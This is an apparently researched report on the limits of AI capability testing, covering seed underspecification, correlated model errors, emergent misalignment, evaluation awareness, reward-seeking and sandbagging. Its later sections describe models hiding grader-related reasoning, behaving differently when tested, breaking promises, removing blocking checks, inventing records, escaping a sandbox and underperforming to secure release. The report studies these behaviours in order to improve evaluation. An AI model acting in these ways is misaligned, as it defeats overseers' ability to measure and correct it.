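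METR compared automatic test results with maintainers' judgments of patches for the same 95 issues. Claude Opus 4 had 60 patches that passed the tests, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, but its code was substantially worse than Opus 4's. A difference of a few points on an automatic test is therefore weak evidence about which model is more useful, even if a difference of thirty points is strong evidence.

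To place a system above or below a threshold, a developer needs a ranking that includes at least one system whose real effect someone has measured. The biology trial measured this effect for mid-2025 models. If a new model scores no higher than those models on suitable tests, its developer can argue that it probably doesn't multiply a novice's success on a typical task by more than 2.6 either. If it scores much higher, that limit no longer applies, and the developer would need another trial to set a new one.

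## Systems with the same test results that behave differently

A developer may place a new model below a capability threshold because it scores no higher than an older model whose real-world effects have been measured. This assumes that systems with equal scores have similar effects. But they may have solved different test items, and they may differ in their propensities or in how they respond to unfamiliar material or untested conditions.

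Two systems can have the same total score but give different answers to individual test items. An evaluator can find these differences by comparing each system's *test profile*, the full set of its results on a given set of tests. If the test profiles also match, the evaluator can't tell from the results that the systems behave differently.

### Equal scores from different answers

OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, two open models of the same size, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*). The difference is seven correct answers out of 5,761. But OpenBuddy was better at questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug was better at logical deductions about three objects.

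An accuracy score gives the number of items a model solves but not which ones. If two models each solve 70 items out of 100, the number that both solve can be anywhere from 40 to 70. If it is 40, each model solves 30 items that the other fails, and someone who has both models and can recognise a right answer can solve all 100. A panel that assesses the models separately could therefore place each below a threshold that they would cross together.

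In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared real models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models with comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions, or 16% to 38% when both models were more than 60% accurate. Chance variation between runs can't explain these differences, because the prompts were fixed and the models generated text without randomness. Rewording the prompts might still have changed some answers.

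Systems with similar accuracy can lead to different conclusions if they make different errors. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which software reads patients' notes and records side effects. The true effect of the drug, on the trial's statistical scale, was 1.0. The estimate was 0.37 with a program that was 93.6% accurate, and 1.43 with one that was 93.8% accurate. The first program missed side effects mainly in patients who took the drug, and the second mainly in those who didn't. A third program was only 85% accurate, but its errors were random, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the true effect than the first program's.

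A scale with a single ability score can't represent two models that swap places from task to task. In the two-parameter formula of item response theory, the model with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. Luo and colleagues use a formula that allows for reversals:

log-odds of success = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance between model and item

One study placed 1,348 models and all 5,761 test items on a two-dimensional map, with each model closer to the items on which it did better than its overall level would predict. Items near each other often had the same correct answer. In a navigation task, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another.

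This suggests that some differences between models reflect a leaning towards particular answers. Two versions of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, scored four items apart on a 250-item task. But one did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such leanings from every model's score, two models that had been 14 correct answers apart moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because items with different answers may also differ in content. An evaluator can test for such a leaning by relabelling the options and checking whether a model keeps choosing the same option or the same letter.

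### Errors that models share

To find out whether two models make the same mistakes, we have to allow for the agreement that chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If each is 70% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of items and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 79% of items, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

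Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives each option. With four options, two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option by chance only a third of the time, so chance agreement in the example falls from 58% to 52%.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, to 130 models. It sorted them into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause of this trend.

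Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% across 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many even when their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both failed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

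Faulty answer keys may account for part of this overlap. When a question's key is wrong, good models will give the same answer and all be marked wrong. As a model improves, such questions make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

Averages over pairs of models also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models on a mixture of largely solved benchmarks. All 15 failed the same 16 of the 480 questions (3.3%), while a standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%. On harder questions from MMLU-Pro, the observed rate was 3.0% and the predicted rate was 0.5%.

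These results are compatible with Yang and Wang's because leading models share more errors than chance would produce, but far from all of them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two models with equal scores are interchangeable, or that one will catch the other's mistakes. Evaluators often use a language model to grade another model's answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when acting as judges, about the same as the correlation among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a freely downloadable one was only 0.07.

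When a model grades two others, errors it shares with one of them can reverse their ranking. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family graded two models without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

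### Copies that differ only in their random seed

Two systems can also agree on nearly every test item and still respond differently to unfamiliar ones. The clearest evidence comes from training the same system repeatedly and changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the program's random choices, including some or all of the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

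McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started with 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, an early language model. They then *fine-tuned* each copy, which means they trained it further on a particular task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

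Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the familiar kind. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples. The formula above gives an error consistency of at least 0.74, so the copies had very similar test profiles as well as similar scores.

The researchers then gave the copies sentences designed to make shortcuts fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a system that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will answer that it does. On examples of this kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Evidently some copies relied on the shortcut much more than others. In ordinary text, sentences with the same words usually have related meanings, so the shortcut rarely produced wrong answers on the familiar examples.

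Later work found a corresponding difference inside the copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes evidence that the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate "basins", which are regions of possible weight settings where the error on the training task is low. Training had produced two different solutions to the same task that were indistinguishable by their ordinary scores.

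In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that this problem is widespread. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out data (data of the same kind as the training data but not used in training). The held-out score then can't determine which of these systems the developer gets.

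A standard model of an epidemic illustrates how systems with the same test results can behave differently. In this model, the early growth rate equals the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of the illness. Suppose one disease has a transmission rate of 0.3 per day and lasts ten days, and another has a rate of 1.2 per day and lasts one day. Both initially grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, so the same early case counts fit both. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak of the first epidemic and about 1.5% at the peak of the second.

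D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different seeds and tested them on ordinary photographs and altered versions of them. The standard deviation in the table measures how far a typical copy is from the average.

| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
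| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Pixelation made every copy much less accurate, a common problem when a system is tested on data unlike its training data. It also made the copies' accuracy vary about 24 times as much as it did on ordinary images, and this variation is the sign of underspecification. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones. The problem persisted in a larger classifier first trained on 300 million images. The accuracy of its copies had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

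Systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models to rely on different features of the same images. Three of the models gave the same answer about whether a man in a photograph was wearing glasses while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that performance on familiar data can't show which model will do best on unfamiliar data without an added assumption about which features matter.

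### Does the seed matter in large language models?

BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may be more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 complete training runs of language models with between 14 million and 410 million weights. Training generally went much the same way whatever the seed, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models gave to the next word or word fragment. These probabilities diverged at one stage of training, then moved closer together again in larger models but not in smaller ones.

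*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three standard training runs, with different seeds, for models with three billion weights. The runs averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of ordinary benchmarks. On a grammar test, they differed by up to 1.6 points, about three times the spread of the averages but still small.

These results are reassuring about average scores on ordinary tests. But the 100 copies of BERT also had stable scores on those tests, and diverged only on sentences designed to defeat a shortcut. A stable average therefore doesn't show that a training process avoids underspecification.

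*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 266 models that differed only in their pretraining seed, each taken at the point where it predicted held-out data as well as the others. After fine-tuning, the models differed widely in how well they generalised. The researchers also fine-tuned seven pretrained models 14 times each. The better ones never scored below 0.31 on the study's measure of generalisation, while the worst never scored above 0.10. In a replication with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds, the seed accounted for 73.6% of the variation.

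The researchers couldn't trace a good result to the starting weights or the data order alone. A seed's original result barely predicted how its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other starting weights. A developer therefore couldn't reuse either one from a successful run and expect another success.

Training a leading model dozens of times would be prohibitively expensive, so nobody knows how strongly the seed affects its performance on unusual tasks. Evidence from smaller models suggests that its ordinary benchmark scores would barely change, but doesn't justify the same confidence about unfamiliar material. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on a *stress test*, one designed to expose a particular weakness, describes an individual set of weights rather than the method that produced it. Capability categories should also apply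 to individual sets of weights. If Heron's developer retrains Heron with the same data and method, the new version needs its own assessment even if it also scores 62%.

### Equal ability, different propensities

Capability tests measure whether a system's answers are right, so they reveal little about its propensities. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 systems to rate how similar two sentences are, and found that the systems differed in their propensities. All were about equally good at the task, and their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then asked the systems to compare, for example, "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking". A system without gender stereotypes should give both pairs the same rating.

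The team checked how closely the systems' ratings followed the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 for some systems and 0.7 for others, although all were trained the same way with different random seeds. Accuracy on the original task was only weakly related to this correlation, so choosing the most accurate system would have been a poor way to avoid stereotypes.

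A small amount of further training can change a model's propensities far more. In January 2026, Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* what they call *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions that weren't about programming.

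On eight questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. These included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With a more capable model, GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers had selected the questions, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would give misaligned answers in ordinary use.

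The most informative control was a model trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. This model almost never gave misaligned answers. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, which depended on what the request implied about why the code was written.

Both models were trained to write the same code, so a programming test would be a poor way to tell them apart. They could reasonably belong in the same capability category for cybersecurity, but a developer would want to restrict their use very differently. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that could sabotage organisations has the same limitation, because it is based on a system's abilities and access rather than its inclination to sabotage.

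Evaluators can detect a difference like this if they ask suitable questions and collect enough answers. A rare tendency is as easy to miss in a short test as a rare ability.

### Conditions that no test included

Some differences in behavior appear only under a condition that the tests don't include. Researchers have deliberately built models that behave normally until a hidden condition is met.

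The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed used in fine-tuning. For two of the copies, they compared the predicted risk with how often patients actually had the disease. The two copies were almost equally reliable on the four types of camera in the training data but differed markedly on a fifth. A hospital that tested both copies only with the first four types would have had no reason to prefer either, and could not have discovered the difference until it used the fifth.

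Each trained copy of a system may fail under different conditions. In a mathematical analysis of a simple neural network, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small shift in the input data, tailored to one trained copy, could roughly triple that copy's error. The same shift hardly affected an independently trained copy that had the same error on unshifted data. An evaluator who found one copy's weakness would therefore learn little about where to look for the other's. The network was much simpler than a language model and the shift was chosen to increase error, so the result doesn't show how often such conditions arise in practice.

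For language models, the untested condition could be a longer task, a new tool or an unusual combination of instructions. It could also be the absence of any sign of a test, because a model that can detect tests may behave differently without such signs.

### Whether a larger battery of tests would help

If two systems differ, some test must be able to separate them. Running more tests works when the new tests cover the situations in which the systems diverge. McCoy and colleagues separated their copies of BERT by adding sentences designed to defeat shortcuts, and photographs from the fifth camera would have been enough to separate the eye-disease systems.

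More tests can also help rule out frequent differences between two systems on a known kind of task. Suppose two systems give the same answers to 10,000 items drawn at random from actual use. An evaluator can then be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 0.03% of such items, because at that rate the chance of finding no difference would be (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is strong evidence of similarity, although ten million uses could still produce 3,000 differences. The estimate applies only while people keep using the systems in the same way, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses requests to find a weakness.

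Extra tests add little if they don't cover the behavior on which systems differ. McCoy and colleagues' stress test had six main categories. Their copies performed fairly consistently on five of them, but accuracy on the sixth ranged from 5% to 55%. An evaluator who used only the five consistent categories would have run many extra tests and still concluded that the copies were much alike.

Passing one stress test also does not show that a system will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 versions of BERT a dozen stress tests of language understanding, including the one by McCoy and colleagues. The versions' results on different tests were mostly weakly correlated, except where two tests targeted the same weakness. For McCoy and colleagues' test, the correlations with the other 11 ranged from −0.1 to 0.2. Selecting only the versions that did best on that test would have left a group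 whose results on the other tests varied nearly as much as the original group's.

A battery can't cover every combination of conditions either. Thirty features of a task that are each present or absent, such as internet access, can combine in more than a billion ways, and a million test items would cover at most 0.1% of them. Evaluators normally assume that a system will behave similarly in similar situations, so they don't need to test every combination. This assumption is often reasonable, but the seed experiments show that two systems can satisfy it equally well on familiar material and then diverge on slightly different material.

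Large test batteries also produce false alarms. If an evaluator runs 100 independent tests on two identical systems and counts any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the systems will appear to differ on about five tests. The evaluator has to repeat those tests with new items before treating the differences as real.

Suppose Heron and a retrained copy both retrieve 62% of the hidden files. Heron finds them by mapping the network, while the copy guesses common folder names, which the designers of the exercises happened to use. If the developer renames the folders, the copy fails, and the battery distinguishes the two systems. The developer then retrains the copy until it passes the new exercises too. The two might still behave differently when a security program starts watching them, but none of the exercises includes one. Adding such a program would reveal that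 difference if it exists, but other conditions would remain untested, and no finite battery can rule out every possible difference.

Evaluators also have to think of the condition before they can write a test for it. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) argues that benchmarks can hint at new behaviour but can't discover it. For example, if a model does much better on one of two tests that should measure the same skill, investigators know where to look, but they still have to read the outputs to find out what the model is doing. Once they have identified the behaviour, evaluators can build a test for it, as OpenAI did after its long-running model escaped its sandbox.

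A panel that relies on matching scores should therefore state why it expects the match to hold when the systems are in use. For Heron and its copy, the reason might be that both map the network before searching it. An evaluator can test that claim by changing the layout of the network, removing the map-making tools or giving both systems a false map. Running a thousand more exercises with the same folder names would make the panel more confident in the 62% figure but would not test the claim.

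## Systems that recognise they are being tested

A battery of tests may not show how a system behaves when it is not being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with than ordinary measurement errors. Chance errors shrink as an evaluator collects more results, and an evaluator can correct a constant bias after comparing the test with real use once. With evaluation awareness, testing changes the behaviour that evaluators want to measure, and the size of the change depends on how well the system recognises tests. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, likens this to the observer effect in science.

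Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 10% of real tasks but in only 2% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 6%. Its successor deletes files at the same two rates but recognises 90% of the tests, so the measured rate falls to 2.8% and the successor looks much safer. An evaluator who corrected this result by the first model's ratio of real to measured rates (10/6) would estimate 4.7%, less than half the true rate of 10%.

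### Recognition that a model states

In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to distinguish tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The transcripts were split equally between tests and real use, and also between chats and agent sessions, in which a model uses tools. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agent sessions. People scored 0.996 on the agent sessions and 0.81 on the chats, where the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77.

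The models' explanations of their answers revealed some of the clues they used, such as unusual formatting and artificial web pages, and the strongest models sometimes named the benchmark. But all of them answered "test" too often, and some treated the question itself as a clue. The experiment therefore measured what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted.

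To find out how often models notice unprompted that they are being tested, evaluators read the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1% to 2%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tracks the rate through part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. During this part, an automatic grader scored the model's attempts at tasks, and training strengthened the behaviour that scored well. None of the training tasks were alignment tasks, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Even so, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

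Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit, *metagaming*, which they define as reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. It became more common on both alignment and capability tests, even where the total amount of reasoning barely changed. It was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

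These rates depend on how researchers read the reasoning. During o3's training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever was grading it, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual review. A critic, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes their reading of some transcripts. A commenter in the forum discussion *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* says that turning a model's reasoning into one coherent story is like reading tea leaves.

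Chinese models, like American ones, can recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. The company Neo Research found evaluation awareness in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

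### Recognition that a model doesn't state

A model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites such a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's activations found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

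Counting a model's written remarks about being tested can therefore mislead in either direction. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and that the newer model is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. If a future model shows fewer signs, it may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

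OpenAI had the same problem with o3. One alignment test gives the model a strong incentive to falsify records of readings that exceed a limit. Late in its capability training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts and reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9%. For the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI's safety training may have made the model honest for the right reasons, or it may have taught the model to give the answer that graders reward without writing about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which explanation was correct.

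Other studies also suggest that written remarks are an unreliable guide. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test, and warns that monitoring outputs will systematically miss recognition a model doesn't state. An informal study of 32,000 responses from six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, found that signs of a test in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' remarks did.

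### Guessing what a test is for

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse when they knew they were being tested, the opposite of what most people expect. Their OpenAI study, published on 3 November, examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They compared each model's success rate on a safety test with its success rate in real situations that called for a similar decision.

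Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the test checked whether models respected warnings and that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The rates in real cases are far above those that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in ordinary traffic, perhaps because a task that contains a warning looks more like a test.

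The models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, but their behaviour depended on what they inferred the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was only 22.8% when it inferred the opposite purpose and took the test to be about *prompt injection*, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. A model that expects such an attack has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file.

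These differences are large enough to affect comparisons between models. Suppose two models always guess, and each succeeds 61.3% of the time after guessing right and 22.8% after guessing wrong. If the first guesses right 80% of the time and the second 40%, they will score about 54% and 38%, even if they treat real warnings identically.

Comparing right and wrong guesses doesn't prove that the guesses caused the behaviour, because a clearly worded warning might make both the purpose of the test and the right action more obvious. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models about the task. Telling them it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its true purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a false one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that wrong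 guesses explain the whole gap, because telling a model that a test is about respecting warnings is close to telling it to respect them.

The researchers acknowledge that they matched test cases to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often, which fits the researchers' explanation. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use.

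Earlier experiments described by Hobbhahn had suggested the opposite, since removing a model's evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it decreased such behaviour. The two findings are compatible if models usually guess the purpose of a deception test correctly but often misread a test about warnings. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in a different model, Qwen3-32B. When its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, the model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply than when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its boundaries. An evaluator who records only whether a model suspects a test will miss what the model thinks the test is for.

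### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model that changes its behaviour to suit the supposed purpose of a test may be aiming to satisfy the grader rather than its developers. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to do what they intend. In July 2026 the team distinguished the two by changing what models believe the grader rewards.

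The researchers put the new beliefs into invented memos, articles and papers, and trained the models on those. Stating the beliefs in the prompt would have been simpler, but they were false and often implausible, so a model might not have accepted them and might have recognised the prompt as a test. When the researchers tried such a prompt on GPT-5.5, the model did treat it as a test, and wrote code in the style that users preferred instead of the style the grader preferred.

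They first used harmless choices of coding style, such as two ways of building a list in Python. One copy of a model learned from about 9,200 documents that the grader prefers the first way and users prefer the second. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = rate of the first way in copy 1 − rate of the first way in copy 2

If the copies use the first way in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The documents have to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and use the style to please them.

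The team tested the method on models it had trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. According to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a second model, which cheated less thoroughly, changed far less.

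The researchers then applied the method to o3 before its safety training. During its capability training, the model increasingly sided with the grader on coding style, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. They also ran an honesty test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to complete the task.

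| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% |

In the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were nearly 70 times as high under the first belief as under the second, compared with about twice as high in the early version. An evaluator who saw only the 9% might have called the late version honest without knowing that its honesty depended on a belief about the grader.

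The absolute rates need careful interpretation. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The results also come from unreleased versions of o3 without safety training, on a limited set of tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on an open model, Olmo 3, during a course and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had much less training of this kind, but nobody has tested whether that explains the difference.

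Anthropic found a related dependence on graders when it deliberately trained a version of Claude on its worst training tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes this work by Qi and colleagues (August 2026). The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated often but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. Here too, expecting a grade made the model behave worse, so hiding every sign of grading would have made it look safer than it was.

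### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness matters most for capability categories if a model uses it to hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats sandbagging as a real possibility. A person might instruct a model to do it, or the model might choose to, for instance to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

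Even a small chance of sandbagging can undermine a rule-out. In the earlier example, Heron's failure on a mapping task reduced its probability of being above the threshold from 10% to about 0.6%, below the panel's 1% cut-off. That calculation assumed that a system above the threshold would fail only 5% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that such a system would fail on purpose, it would fail 14.5% of the time (5% + 10% of the remaining 95%). Heron's probability would then fall only to about 1.8%, which is above the cut-off, so the panel should apply the safeguards. In this example, any chance of sandbagging above about 3.4% would keep Heron's probability above the cut-off.

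Better prompts and tools don't solve this problem. Even if they eliminated every accidental failure, the 10% chance of a deliberate one would leave the estimate for Heron at about 1.2%. Ten failures would be strong evidence against bad luck, but they would do little to rule out sandbagging, because a system that hides an ability once will probably hide it again.

A model's likelihood of sandbagging without instructions depends heavily on whether it has a reason to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a question-answering test in which the model learns that a high score will prevent its release. The released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7% late in its capability training, and reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.5%. In a version where a *low* score would prevent release, signs of evaluation awareness didn't increase significantly during training. Most capability tests don't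 mention such consequences, so these figures aren't estimates of how often models sandbag in general. But models can learn from public documents that dangerous abilities lead to restrictions, so a developer can't assume that a model will sandbag only when a test mentions them.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers' main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, and says it will keep using other lines of argument alongside behavioural tests. OpenAI warns that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore need to recheck the realism of old tests with each new model.

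*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Adding realistic detail, such as a convincing company network, may therefore do little if there is no apparent reason for anyone to request the task. In the same study, removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated recognition, even in capable models. This is an easy fix, but if customers use such instructions, the test no longer represents how they use the model.

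A test can also mislead evaluators even when the model does not recognise it as a test. In an example from *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a model mistakes a test for real work designing a company's security systems, and its developer later uses it for a different kind of cybersecurity work. The model behaves naturally in the test, but the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in the later work.

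Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, argues that a model's behaviour in tests is informative even if it always suspects it is being tested, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. It would then have no basis for behaving differently in real use. In a forum comment, Ivanov claims to have built tests that are indistinguishable from real data. Even if current models can't tell them apart, a more capable model might. Some real situations may also be impossible to imitate, such as one in which a model can check that its actions have changed the outside world.

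Testers who replay real tasks do not have to invent a scenario, but OpenAI reports that inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal to the model that it is in a simulation and change its behaviour. Observing real work avoids simulation, but monitors may miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next.

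OpenAI looks for rare failures by giving other AI agents a large computing budget to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such a search can show that a model is capable of this behaviour, but not how often it occurs, because the agents choose the situations most likely to provoke it.

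Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising a model for reasoning about graders may teach it to hide that reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that reduced o3's covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to the task, from 13% to 0.4% in tests. OpenAI cautions that greater awareness of being tested may have distorted this result, and according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two further remedies: limiting what models learn about tests during training, and suppressing the model's internal recognition of tests.

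OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This shows developers when a test no longer predicts real use well, whatever the cause, but it requires real cases to compare with the test. Coding records contain many ignored warnings, but nobody has a collection of real cases in which a model had the opportunity to help build a biological weapon and no safeguard would have stopped it.

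## What behaviour alone can establish, and what internal evidence adds

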